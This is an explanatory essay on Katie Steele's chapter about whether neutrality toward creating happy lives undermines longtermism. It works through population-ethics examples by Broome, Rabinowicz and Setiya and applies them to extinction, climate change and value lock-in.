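# Katie Steele on longtermism and neutrality about adding more lives

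## The paper and the dispute it enters

"Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives" is a chapter by Katie Steele, a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better should rank among the most important moral aims today. Some critics reply that longtermists are wrong about the value of creating people, because an extra happy life does not make the world better. Steele asks whether that reply defeats longtermism. She answers that it does not in *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), the handout for an early version of the paper. Even on the critics' view, creating enough future people can offset large losses to people alive today, which is also hard to accept.

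Steele presented an early version of the chapter at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm on 14 September 2022. That December she wrote about the subject for general readers in "Longtermism", published in *The Conversation*. Oxford University Press published the chapter, open access, on 2 September 2025. The volume's editors all have ties to the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre where much of the academic literature on longtermism appeared. Hilary Greaves was its founding director from 2017 to 2022, and her co-editors, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, are both affiliates. The institute's complete list, *All GPI working papers*, has nothing by Steele, so the chapter did not begin as a working paper there.

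### Longtermism, the total view and neutrality

The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, and his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future: A Million-Year View* brought it to a wide public. Steele explains longtermism as an extension of a principle of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good. Effective altruists began by asking for equal concern for people wherever they live, and longtermists extend that concern to people whenever they live.

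Equal concern for future people does not settle whether it is good to have more of them. A hiker who drops broken glass on a path may injure a child next week or one a century from now, and most people would agree that the date makes no difference to the harm. Whether it would have been a loss if the later child had never been born is a separate question. That question belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

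On the total view, the simplest theory in that field, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for that person. Suppose a world contains two people, each with welfare 5. Adding a third person at 5 without affecting the other two raises the total from 10 to 15, which makes the world better. Adding a third person at −5 instead lowers the total to 5, which makes it worse. MacAskill defends a similar view, on which adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a level slightly above zero. He concludes that, if people are well enough off, a civilisation that is "twice as long or twice as large is twice as ...".

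The total view ranks populations by their total wellbeing, which can grow because lives get better or because there are more of them. So for any population of people with good lives, the total view implies that some much larger population, whose lives are barely worth living, is better. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and many of them regard it as reason enough to seek a different view.

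One option they consider is neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself, while adding a person with a bad life makes it worse. In the small example, adding the third person at 5 no longer improves the world, but adding the third person at −5 still worsens it. The words "in itself" exclude effects on other people, such as a new child delighting her parents or crowding a classroom, which still count in the ordinary way. The slogan comes from Jan Narveson's 1973 article "Moral Problems of Population": morality favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people.

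In the 2025 chapter, Steele states neutrality in terms of a "bearer of welfare". She holds that a world with one additional bearer, whose welfare is above zero, is neither better nor worse than a world without it. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, a student's response to the chapter, quotes her sentence. Other philosophers frame neutrality as a claim about reasons for action. Joe Carlsmith, who rejects it in *Against neutrality about creating happy lives*, describes it as the idea that the wonderful life someone would live is not itself a reason to create them. Steele's version concerns which outcomes are better, as do longtermist calculations.

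Much of neutrality's appeal comes from person-affecting views, which hold that what matters is how outcomes are better or worse for particular people. Someone who never exists is not badly off, so it is hard to say who loses when a life is not added. But neutrality is a narrower claim, since it concerns only adding people. Someone who accepts it can still think that the happier of two possible future populations of the same size is better, even if they have no members in common.

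### Two routes to longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, which also appears in the 2025 volume directly before Steele's paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) distinguish between ways of affecting the far future. One is to reduce the risk of premature human extinction, so that more good lives follow. Another is to influence which lasting condition humanity ends up in if it survives, so that later generations live better. Steele's *Conversation* article gives an example for each. An engineered pathogen could wipe out humanity, and a tyranny that used AI to make itself inescapable could leave humanity alive but miserable for as long as the regime held.

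The extinction route rests on a calculation that Kieran Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 essay in the *Boston Review*, lays out. Suppose humanity lasts another million years, a typical span for a mammalian species, at a tenth of today's population of about 8 billion. That is 800 million people at a time, replaced about ten thousand times, or 8 trillion future people. An action that cuts the probability of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, then saves 8 million lives in expectation. Anyone who maximises expected welfare and takes the lives to be about equally good should prefer that action to saving a million people today.

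A similar multiplication works when the population is fixed. Suppose the 8 trillion people will exist in any case, and a reform has a one-in-a-million chance of raising each person's welfare from 5 to 6. The expected gain is 8 million units of welfare.

Neutrality removes the 8 million expected lives from the benefits of preventing extinction, because those are extra lives. (Extinction would still be a calamity for the people it killed, but they number in the billions at most.) It doesn't affect the reform's 8 million units, because the reform changes how well people live, not how many of them there are. MacAskill accepts in his book that a believer in neutrality might well think it far more important for the future to be good than to be long. So neutrality cannot refute longtermism outright, but it threatens the argument for preventing extinction, the movement's best-known priority, which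 would be a considerable result if the objection held.

### The critics who appeal to neutrality

Steele answers Setiya at greater length than any other critic. Setiya sees that he can't rest his case on the general unpopularity of utilitarianism, the theory that people must always do whatever maximises total welfare. A longtermist can accept that people may favour their own families and must respect the rights of others, and still apply the multiplication to the rest of morality, which Setiya calls altruism or charity. For example, someone who gives away only a tenth of her income still has to decide where it should go.

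Setiya therefore objects to the multiplication itself, which gives weight to the happiness of people who will exist only if humanity survives. He thinks MacAskill's case for doing so depends on contentious claims in population ethics. If neutrality is right, he writes in a passage that Steele puts at the top of her handout, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". Small risks of extinction would then no longer outweigh everything else. Setiya allows that people may be doing much less than they should about pandemics, nuclear war and the lock-in of bad values, but he thinks the truth is far closer to common sense than MacAskill does. To illustrate this, he compares world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity and complete extinction. Steele later uses this comparison against him.

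For a talk that Long Now Boston hosted in December 2022, he also proposed caring about whether the human story continues, with injustice and ignorance still to be overcome, rather than about how many lives it contains. This gives him a reason to regret extinction that does not grow with the number of future people, so it is no stronger if there would be 8 trillion of them than if there would be 8 billion.

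Richard Chappell objected to the essay on other grounds in *Puzzles for everyone*. He points out that Setiya dismisses the total view because of the repugnant conclusion but mentions no problems with neutrality, so a reader could easily take neutrality for common sense with no drawbacks.

Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues that longtermism centres on the claim that there is intrinsic value in adding each new happy being to the world, which he calls "the Heart". His evidence for this reading of longtermism is a thought experiment in which an asteroid will destroy the Earth in 200 years unless someone stops it. If longtermists cared only about improving the lives of people in the distant future, they could relax on hearing this, since there would be no such people. In fact they would want to spend heavily on stopping the asteroid.

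Bramble argues against the Heart by imagining a far-off utopia whose inhabitants have nothing left to discover or achieve and who decide, unanimously and contentedly, to have no children. Their choice prevents trillions of happy lives, yet he finds nothing in it to regret. He suggests that when other extinctions trouble us, we are responding to how sad they are and mistaking the sadness for badness. The utopia is a good test for anyone sure that the missing lives explain why extinction is bad. The asteroid case is weaker evidence about longtermism. It shows that longtermists want future people to exist, which they openly say, but a longtermist who gave up the Heart could still care about how well future people will live.

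Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, is more guarded. He writes that neutrality, if correct, would be a "severe challenge" to longtermism, and that MacAskill dismisses it too quickly for a view that Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts, among others, think roughly right. Plant objects partly to the framing. MacAskill's premise that future people count sounds uncontroversial, and people tend to hear it as a claim about distance, as if the year 3000 were a remote country. But people in remote countries exist whatever we do, whereas nearly everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on choices made now. The premise that "hypothetical people count" would be more controversial.

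Plant has another argument, which applies more widely than neutrality. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Suppose one policy leads to Angela's existence and another to the happier Bob's. The second is not better for Angela, who would never live under it, and Plant thinks it is not better for Bob either, because existence is never better for a person than non-existence. On a strict person-affecting view, then, hardly anything we do can make the far future better for anyone in it, even if the number of people stays the same. This would undercut the case for the reform as well as the case for preventing extinction. But the premise is also much harder to accept than neutrality, since it implies that nobody could complain about a policy that makes the distant future wretched, as long as the lives in it are still worth living and different people would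 have lived otherwise.

### Steele's extension of the robustness check

Longtermists had anticipated some of this. Greaves and MacAskill devote a section of their paper to the argument's robustness, meaning whether its conclusion survives changes to its assumptions. According to Steele, longtermists rely less on the total view by considering populations of a fixed size. They then need to assume only that large enough gains to people in the far future can make up for some losses to people nearer in time, at least if the future people would otherwise be badly off. Many people who reject the total view would agree.

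Steele extends the check to comparisons between populations of different sizes. She replaces the total view with neutrality and works out what follows for people alive today. The extension matters in practice because few choices with effects centuries from now would leave the number of future people unchanged. Her thesis is that longtermists' conclusions do not depend on one idiosyncratic moral premise that a critic could reject.

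Steele disputes one step in Setiya's reasoning. He argues that because extra lives add no value, morality goes back to roughly where common sense had it. That would follow if adding neutral lives were like adding zero to a sum. Steele argues that it is not, because neutrality is what the philosopher John Broome calls "greedy": added lives can cancel real gains or losses to other people. The abstract of her seminar, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022), contrasts neutrality with the total view, on which enough additional good lives can *outweigh* any deterioration in the lives of present people, making the outcome better overall. Under neutrality they cannot do that, but they can still *offset* an extreme deterioration, so that the outcome is not worse.

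Steele stops short of promoting the longtermist movement. In the *Conversation* article she warns against rash predictions about unfamiliar threats, and suggests that building solidarity and stronger shared institutions may prepare the world better than projects aimed at particular catastrophes. She also leaves open what an altruist should do about long odds. A 1 percent chance of helping a trillion people helps 10 billion in expectation, ten times as many as helping a billion for certain, but many would still call it gambling with lives. She advises anyone who wants to resist longtermist calls to action to dispute the empirical assumptions, such as the assumption that we can change the probability of a given disaster. Hayden Wilkinson reaches a similar view in *How to neglect the long term* through a series of impossibility results. He suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds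 has greater drawbacks than accepting it, and that its opponents have a better chance if they appeal to descriptive facts.

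## Working out what neutrality implies

Steele's claim that added lives can cancel gains and losses to other people follows from neutrality and a few assumptions about what "better" means. In her handout, she derives it from small examples that list the welfare levels of particular people. In the outcome (2, 3, –), one person is at 2, another is at 3, and a third never exists.

### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

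Steele starts with three outcomes:

- A = (2, 3, –)
- B = (2, 3, 4)
- C = (2, 3, 5)

B and C each add one good life to A, so neutrality implies that neither is better or worse than A. But they cannot both be exactly as good as A, because equal goodness is transitive, and B and C would then be exactly as good as each other. C is better than B, since both contain the same three people, and the third is better off in C while the others are unaffected.

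Broome (2005) uses an argument of this form in *Should We Value Population?* to show that if "neutral" meant "equally good", at most one level of welfare could be neutral. Adding a life above that level would improve the world, and adding one below it would make the world worse. But people attracted to neutrality think it applies to good lives of many kinds, not just to lives at a single level.

The solution is to treat A and B as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between staying in France with his mother, who desperately needs him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. Plausibly neither choice is better. But if they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer journey, would make that choice better, and it doesn't seem to. Similarly,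 raising the third person from 4 to 5 is an improvement, but the result is still not better than A.

This is not a contradiction, because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. The rest of the derivation depends on the fact that "better than" is transitive.

### The neutral range

The neutral range is the span of welfare levels at which an added life makes the world neither better nor worse. Steele's range starts at zero and has no upper limit, so it covers every good life and no bad one. This implies that it is bad to create miserable people but not good to create happy ones, a view philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.

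The lower bound of the neutral range is hard to move from zero. The Lund philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, points out that if the range started below zero, someone could add a life that is bad for the person living it without making the world worse. With a range starting above zero, adding a person whose life is modestly good for her and harms nobody else would make the world worse.

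There is more room for disagreement about the upper bound. Broome says the range may extend to infinity, but he notes some people think an extremely good life does improve the world. Rabinowicz works with a finite range, and Steele describes his version as more "moderate". If the range runs from 0 to 10, adding a person at 4 is neutral but adding a person at 12 makes the world better. According to *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, Steele also leaves the range unbounded in her 2025 chapter and contrasts this with a moderate version whose upper bound is not far above zero.

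How wide the neutral range should be depends partly on why someone accepts one. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), which argues against such ranges, mentions two motives. Some philosophers believe that existing and never existing cannot be compared in value for the person concerned. That reason applies to a wonderful life as much as to a mediocre one, so it favours a range with no upper bound. Others want to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and for them a modest range is enough, since it covers lives barely worth living.

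### Comparing populations of the same size

Neutrality applies only to added lives, so anyone who accepts it needs a separate rule for comparing outcomes with the same number of people. Steele considers a totalist rule, which ranks these outcomes by total welfare, and a person-affecting rule.

The two rules can disagree when different people exist. The outcomes (5, 6, –) and (5, –, 2) each contain two people, but the second person exists only in the former and the third only in the latter. On the totalist rule, (5, 6, –) is better because its total is 11 rather than 7. On a strictly person-affecting rule, neither is better, because the one person who exists in both has the same welfare in each, and the others have no welfare level in the outcome where they are absent. Plant's example of Angela and the happier Bob has the same structure.

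Steele finds the totalist rule less greedy than the person-affecting rule. The totalist rule ranks every pair of populations of the same size, so incommensurability arises only when the sizes differ. Under the person-affecting rule, incommensurability can arise whenever the populations contain different people, and Plant expects any large policy to change which people exist.

Steele thinks Broome "seems to assume" a thoroughly person-affecting version of neutrality. His 2005 paper does not settle whether he does. The same-size populations he compares there contain exactly the same people, and he asks readers to grant only that a large enough gain to one person can outweigh a smaller loss to another. His preferred theory, as Rabinowicz summarises it, adds up welfare above a single level regardless of who the people are. But he offers this theory as a replacement for neutrality, so it is weak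 evidence about which version of neutrality he meant to reject.

### How added lives cancel losses and gains

Steele takes her main example from Rabinowicz, who adapted it from a puzzle of Derek Parfit's and named the three people Adam, Eve and Cain. In her lettering the outcomes are:

- D = (3, 4, –)
- E = (3, 4, 1)
- F = (3, 3, 3)
- G = (3, 3, –)

In the move from D to F, Eve's welfare falls from 4 to 3, Adam is unaffected, and Cain comes into existence with a good life. If adding Cain is neutral, F ought to be worse than D, since Eve's loss is the only other change.

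Comparing both populations with E shows why F is not worse than D. E is D with Cain added at 1, which is in the neutral range, so D is not better than E. F contains the same three people as E, but Cain is 2 units better off and Eve only 1 unit worse off, so the total is 9 rather than 8, and everyone has an equal share. F is therefore plausibly better than E. If D were better than F, then by transitivity D would also be better than E, which neutrality rules out.

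Similarly, in the move from G to E, Eve rises from 3 to 4 and Cain comes into existence at 1. E is not better than G, even though Eve gains and adding Cain is neutral. This follows from comparing both with F, which is G with Cain added at 3. F is better than E, so if E were better than G, F would be better than G too. But F only adds a life to G, so it is not better than G.

The same premises show that D and F are incommensurable. D is better than G because Eve is better off in D and Adam is unaffected. So if F were better than D or equally good, F would be better than G, which neutrality rules out. A similar argument shows that G and E are incommensurable. If G were better than E or equally good, D would be better than E, which is also ruled out.

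Broome calls this greediness and thinks it conflicts with the original intuition, on which a bad thing plus a neutral thing should be bad overall. Rabinowicz accepts the derivation but disputes that there is a conflict.

Gains to more people can offset larger losses. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam and Eve begin at 30 and 40, and a hundred people come into existence at 1. A further change then brings everyone to 3, so Adam and Eve lose 64 units between them and the newcomers gain 200. If that change is an improvement, the final outcome is not worse than the one in which Adam and Eve lived alone at 30 and 40. Rabinowicz concedes that this assumption is less secure than it was for F and E. Each newcomer gains 2 units while Eve loses 37, and some people would deny that many small gains can make up for such large losses. The totalist rule counts the change as an improvement, since the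 total rises from 170 to 306. So although the rule is less greedy where identities differ, it also commits its supporters to offsets that someone less willing to add up small gains could reject.

Steele gives a general method for constructing such cases. She starts with any outcome A and adds lives at the very bottom of the neutral range to get outcome B. Any outcome C that is better than B and has the same population size will be incommensurable with A, even if the original people have lost a great deal. This holds for Steele's neutral range, which has no upper limit. If the range has an upper limit, transitivity still guarantees that C is not worse than A, but C could be better than A if the added people are well enough off.

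### A formula for checking the results

Population ethicists have a standard model for calculating such results without working through each chain of comparisons. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a version in 1996, and Rabinowicz uses it under the name neutral-range utilitarianism. Thornley states it clearly in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*. The model combines a neutral range with the totalist rule for populations of the same size, though it is not Steele's own formula.

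Choose a welfare level c in the neutral range. Subtract c from each person's welfare and add up the results:

V(c) = Σ (welfare − c)

One outcome is at least as good as another if and only if its sum is at least as high for every c in the range. If one outcome has the higher sum for some values of c and the other has the higher sum for others, the two are incommensurable. If c had a single value, every pair of outcomes would be comparable, which is why Broome says the greediness comes from having a range.

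For the four outcomes, the sums at three values of c are:

| Outcome | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = (3, 4, –) | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| E = (3, 4, 1) | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| F = (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| G = (3, 3, –) | 6 | 2 | −2 |

F's sum is 9 − 3c and D's is 7 − 2c, so the difference is 2 − c. F is ahead when c is below 2 and D is ahead when c is above 2, which makes them incommensurable. The difference between E and G is also 2 − c. F is ahead of E by 1 at every value of c, because both contain three people and so have 3c subtracted. Thornley proves that c cancels whenever two populations are the same size, so the formula ranks all populations of the same size.

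Adding a life at exactly zero changes the sum by −c, which is never positive, so the formula counts the addition as bad even though the range includes zero as its lower edge. Thornley notes this and thinks it matters little.

He also uses the model to show how far the offsetting can go. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4 and there is initially one person, at 20. Each round lowers her welfare by 1 and adds a person at 2, and this step can be repeated any number of times. After forty rounds, she has a terrible life at −20, and there are forty other people at 2. At c = 0 the sum has risen from 20 to 60, while at c = 4 it has fallen from 16 to −104, so the final outcome is incommensurable with the first.

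The formula also implies a difference between losses and gains. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10 and one person comes into existence at 4. Her life can offset losses to other people of less than 4 units, and it can cancel gains of less than 6. If the range has no upper limit, as on Steele's view, the figure for losses is still 4, but a single added life can cancel a gain of any size, because some value of c will always be high enough to rank the larger population lower.

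The earlier style of argument gives the same answer, so the result is not just a quirk of the formula. Raising Adam and Eve in G from 3 to 100 each and adding Cain at 1 gives (100, 100, 1), which has a total of 201. On the totalist rule, (3, 3, 200) is better, because its total is 206. But (3, 3, 200) is G with a good life added, so it is not better than G. By transitivity, (100, 100, 1) is not better than G either. Someone who cares about equality could object that (3, 3, 200) is not better than (100, 100, 1), but the totalist rule excludes that objection.

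### Broome's example of global warming

Broome's main practical example is global warming, which kills people through extreme weather, tropical disease and heat. In 2005 he expected hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, a later version of the argument, Broome cites research by Tamma Carleton and others that implies about 7 million deaths a year in 2100 if emissions follow a pessimistic path, and about 1.5 million if countries make moderately strenuous efforts to reduce them.

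Warming will also change how many people ever live. Some of the people it kills would have had children, and it will force huge numbers of others to migrate, which affects how many children they have. Broome does not predict whether the population will rise or fall, but he expects the change to be large, since a few extra people now lead to extra people in every later generation.

If neutrality is greedy, the change in population caused by global warming may cancel the badness of the deaths, so we may not be able to set the change aside as neutral and condemn warming for the deaths alone. Broome concludes that anyone who believes in neutrality must regard global warming as "probably not bad, but neutral". By the same reasoning, it would be pointless to calculate the costs and benefits of a tax reform, because taxes affect the population too. He thinks this is absurd and gives up neutrality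 as a claim about goodness, though he allows that people may have no moral responsibility to increase the population even when doing so would be better. He also says that the verdict on warming "depends on the figures", including how many people die, how good the added or missing lives are, and how wide the neutral range is.

Steele thinks his conclusion is too strong. It draws on the person-affecting version of neutrality. On the totalist version, the principle that enough extra lives can offset any loss will not always apply to real choices, and she gives climate change as an example.

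To see what the totalist rule changes, suppose that without warming there would be nine people with welfare 5 each, a total of 45. If warming leads to nine people at 4, the outcome is worse, even if most of them are different people. If it leads to ten people at 4, the total is 40 and the outcome is still worse, because the extra life adds 4 while the other nine people lose 9 in total. If it leads to twelve people at 4, the total is 48 and the two outcomes are incommensurable. So when warming increases the population, the added lives offset the harm only if they contain more welfare than everyone else loses.

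A fall in population is a harder case for Steele's version. Suppose warming leaves eight people at 2, a total of 16, while the cooler world has nine people at 5, a total of 45. The cooler world's sum is then higher by 29 − c. If the neutral range stops at 10, the cooler world is better, as almost anyone would expect. If the range has no upper limit, c can exceed 29, and the cooler world is not better, even though it has one more person and everyone in it has higher welfare.

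## Applying neutrality to longtermist choices

Like most choices that interest longtermists, the climate example involves an action that affects people alive today and also changes how many people live later. In her handout, Steele sets out four maxims about such choices, two that longtermists rely on and two that follow from neutrality.

### The four maxims

Longtermism Additional Lives is the boldest of the four maxims. It holds that adding enough people with positive welfare can make up for any loss to existing people, even if the added lives are barely worth living. The total view implies it. The maxim closely resembles the repugnant conclusion, but it starts from an existing population, whose members bear the loss.

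When the number of future people stays the same, longtermists make a more modest assumption, which the handout calls Longtermism Fixed Lives. On this assumption, large enough gains in the far future can compensate for some losses nearer in time. Suppose the wellbeing of someone alive today falls from 8 to 7, and that of someone who will live a thousand years from now rises from 1 to 6. Many people would call that an improvement. Steele leaves open whether the assumption covers significant losses or only trivial ones, so people with quite different moral views can accept some version of it.

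Neutrality contradicts Additional Lives. But combined with the totalist rule for populations of the same size, it implies a close variant, Longtermism Additional Lives Any Offset. On this maxim, some number of extra lives in the neutral range can offset any loss to existing people, even if those lives are near the bottom of the range. Steele pairs it with Anti-Longtermism Additional Lives Any Offset, on which some number of extra lives in the range can offset any *gain* to existing people, even if those lives are excellent.

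People have a reason to make a sacrifice if future lives outweigh the loss, but not if those lives merely offset it. In the second case, though, nobody can object that the sacrifice makes the world worse.

Subtracting a level c from each person's welfare and summing the results shows how close the two maxims about added lives are. (The numbers here and below are illustrations, not Steele's.) Suppose present people lose 1,000,000 units of welfare in total and n people come into existence at welfare 1. The sum changes by n(1 − c) − 1,000,000. On the total view c is always zero, so the outcome with the added people is better once n exceeds 1,000,000. If there is a neutral range that starts at zero, c can also be higher. With 2,000,000 added people, the sum rises by 1,000,000 at c = 0 and falls by 1,000,000 at c = 1, so the two outcomes are incommensurable. With only 900,000 added people, the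 sum falls at every value of c, so the outcome with the added people is worse.

So on both views, the outcome is worse overall if the loss is accompanied by fewer than a million added lives. Beyond that point, the outcome is better on the total view and not worse under neutrality. The threshold is the same, although someone who hoped that neutrality would protect present people from large sacrifices might have expected it to be higher under neutrality.

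Gains are easier to cancel, since one added life is enough if the neutral range has no upper limit. In that case, if present people gain 1,000,000 units and one person is added at 50 units, the outcome is not an improvement, even though everyone who already existed is better off and the added person has a good life.

An upper limit on the range weakens the anti-longtermist maxim but brings back part of the total view. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, present people lose 100 units, and the added people live at 15, above the range. With ten added people, the sum rises by 50 at c = 0 and falls by 50 at c = 10, so they offset the loss. With thirty, the sum rises by 50 even at c = 10, so they outweigh it. The switch from offsetting to outweighing comes at twenty people. Anyone who accepts a limited range and expects future lives to be wonderful is therefore committed to Additional Lives for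 those lives. The longtermist can again multiply the number of future lives by the value of each, though that value is smaller than before.

How often this matters depends on forecasts of future welfare. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions* includes the objection that applying a limited range requires measuring or assuming the welfare of far-future lives. This is a difficulty, but a rough estimate may be enough if the limit is low, and longtermists who use the total view also have to guess whether future lives will be good.

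### Peace, catastrophe and extinction

Steele quotes Setiya's comparison of world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. The comparison goes back to the final pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where, according to The New York Review of Books, the two disasters are nuclear wars. Setiya writes that most of us think peace is better than the catastrophe and the catastrophe is better than extinction. Many people would see a larger gap between peace and the catastrophe than between the catastrophe and extinction, because billions die. Longtermists think the second gap is larger, because humanity may recover from the catastrophe, while extinction prevents trillions of future lives.

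Steele partly agrees with Setiya. She accepts that, under neutrality, there is no large gap between the catastrophe and extinction, and that the two are plausibly incommensurable. But she adds that peace and extinction are plausibly incommensurable too. Peace would then not be better than extinction, even though it is a huge gain for the people alive today and the people it adds have excellent lives.

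A small model shows how this happens. Two people are alive today, and a third will exist only if humanity survives:

- Peace = (10, 10, 9)
- Catastrophe = (1, 1, 9)
- Extinction = (1, 1, –)

The two present people stand for those the catastrophe kills, and the model leaves out the few survivors who rebuild. Peace is better than the catastrophe, since the same three people exist in both and two of them do much better in peace. The catastrophe differs from extinction only by adding a good life, so by neutrality the two outcomes are incommensurable. The sum for peace minus the sum for extinction is (29 − 3c) − (2 − 2c), or 27 − c. Peace therefore has the higher sum when c is below 27, and extinction does when c is above 27. If the neutral range has no upper limit, neither is better.

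Counting the survivors would not change this result. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, and they would all live longer than if everyone died. That is a solid reason to prefer the catastrophe to extinction, but if the range is unlimited, the added lives can cancel this gain too. So neutrality does not yield the ranking that Setiya himself says most people accept.

If the range stops at 10, the difference between peace and extinction is at least 17, so peace is better. But the model contains only one future person, and the real case could contain trillions. With n future people at 9, the difference is 18 + n(9 − c). At c = 10 this is 18 − n, so nineteen future people are enough to make peace and extinction incommensurable again. Peace is better with any number of future people at 12, which is above the range, but adding more people at 9 makes it harder to say that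 peace is better than extinction.

In *Puzzles for everyone*, Chappell objects that neutrality makes utopia no better, in prospect, than a barren rock. A supporter of neutrality could accept this, since if nobody is alive yet, there is no one for the choice of a future utopia over a lifeless planet to benefit. That reply does not work against Steele's comparison, because people alive today have a great deal to lose from extinction. Steele suggests that the anti-longtermist maxim may be the most disturbing thing about neutrality. The maxim is more awkward than Chappell's objection for Setiya, who wants to turn attention back to the people who will exist anyway.

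### Whether preventing extinction keeps its priority

Suppose a donor can either give present people a sure gain of 1,000 units of welfare or fund a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing humanity's extinction. If the project succeeds, 10 billion more people will live, each at welfare 10. In expectation, the project adds 10,000 lives and 100,000 units of welfare, so on the total view it is a hundred times as good as the sure gain.

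To extend the formula to gambles, the donor can weight each possible sum by its probability for each value of c. Ignoring for now the effect of extinction on people already alive, the project's advantage over the sure gain is 10,000(10 − c) − 1,000, or 99,000 − 10,000c. This is positive when c is below 9.9 and negative when c is above it. If the neutral range has no upper limit, neither option is better. If the range stops at 5, the project is better, with an advantage of 49,000 even at the top of the range.

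On the unlimited version of neutrality, preventing extinction loses its priority, as the critics said it would, but helping present people does not gain priority. A critic therefore cannot argue that the donor should choose the sure gain because it helps actual people while the project's only benefits are extra lives, and needs some other reason for choosing it.

The result is stranger once we count the benefit to present people. If the extinction would come soon, preventing it would save the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so a one-in-a-million chance saves 8,000 of them in expectation. If each would otherwise lose 5 units, the project is worth 40,000 units to present people, forty times the sure gain. If extra lives counted for nothing, this benefit alone would make the project much better than the sure gain. Under neutrality, the project's advantage is instead 139,000 − 10,000c, which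 is negative when c exceeds 13.9. With an unlimited range, then, the project is not better than the sure gain. It is not even better than doing nothing, because adding future people can offset the benefit to people who would otherwise die.

In the abstract of her Stockholm seminar, Steele says that the possible creation of more people can make the plight of present people less important. But she thinks the broader lesson that "really sticks" is that predictions about future people matter morally when we deliberate about actions that affect people today. As with Broome's tax reform, a government could not judge a health programme only by its effects on patients.

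### The quality of future lives

Besides extinction, longtermists worry about threats such as value lock-in, in which one set of values or one regime becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. Steele's example is an inescapable tyranny enabled by AI. City Journal describes MacAskill's project using a graph of human quality of life over time. Preventing extinction makes the line longer, changing humanity's trajectory makes it higher, and MacAskill wants to maximize the area under it.

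The line can be higher without there being more lives, so neutrality does not rule out the value of raising it. Suppose 1,000 people will live at welfare level 8 if a society stays free, while 1,000 different people will live at level 3 if a tyranny takes hold. The maxim Fixed Lives covers this case. On the totalist rule, the free society is better, by 8,000 to 3,000, and the difference grows with the number of people affected.

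On the strictly person-affecting rule, neither future is better, since nobody exists in both. *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë’s Additions*, a paper by a student, names value lock-in and premature extinction as the two threats at issue in Steele's 2025 chapter and concludes that neutrality is indifferent to both. For lock-in, this is right only if neutrality is combined with the person-affecting rule, and it is false on the version of neutrality that Steele uses for her two offset maxims.

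But the totalist rule gives this clear answer only when the populations are exactly the same size. Southan (2022) describes Greaves and MacAskill's argument as one about improving average well-being in a "large and roughly fixed-sized future population". If the neutral range has no upper limit, even a small difference in size causes the same trouble as the fall in population did in the climate example. Suppose the free society has 1,000 people at 8, and the tyranny has 900 people at −2. The free society's advantage is 9,800 − 100c, which is negative when c exceeds 98. A range with no upper limit includes such values, so the free society is not better, even though it has more people, all of them are happy, and everyone under the tyranny has a life that is bad for them.

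A believer in neutrality can avoid this problem by limiting the range. If the range stops at 10, the free society is ahead by at least 8,800. Even a very generous limit, such as the welfare of the best life a human being could have, would give the right answer when the populations are large and nearly equal in size. If one future has 8 trillion people at 3 and the other has 8 trillion and one people at 8, c would have to exceed 40 trillion to prevent the second from being better, and no human life is that good. The drawback of a limit is that adding lives above it improves the world, which restores part of the longtermist case for preventing extinction.

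With such a limit, a longtermist whose forecasts put most future lives inside the neutral range would have reason to move money from preventing threats whose only danger is human extinction, such as an engineered pathogen, to preventing threats that could leave survivors badly off. This would be a smaller change than it sounds, because some longtermists already favour broader priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues that many interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for someone who accepts strong longtermism, and that strong longtermism doesn't require the total view.

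### Steele's advice and Singer's pond

Steele advises opponents of longtermism to dispute whether the maxims apply to real choices. She models this advice on the debate that Peter Singer began in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes, because he can prevent something very bad while sacrificing little. Singer's provocative claim was that affluent people are in the same position every day, since a modest donation could save someone from dying of poverty. Critics can most naturally dispute this claim, for instance by asking whether aid works, because denying the principle behind the pond example means defending a passer-by who walks on.

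According to the handout, rejecting Fixed Lives because we don't seem to face such choices would be like rejecting Singer's principle for the same reason. Steele says much the same of Additional Lives, at least for anyone who wants to avoid parochialism. In her view, longtermism extends Singer's project, and its new claim is that we regularly flout the principle in ordinary choices.

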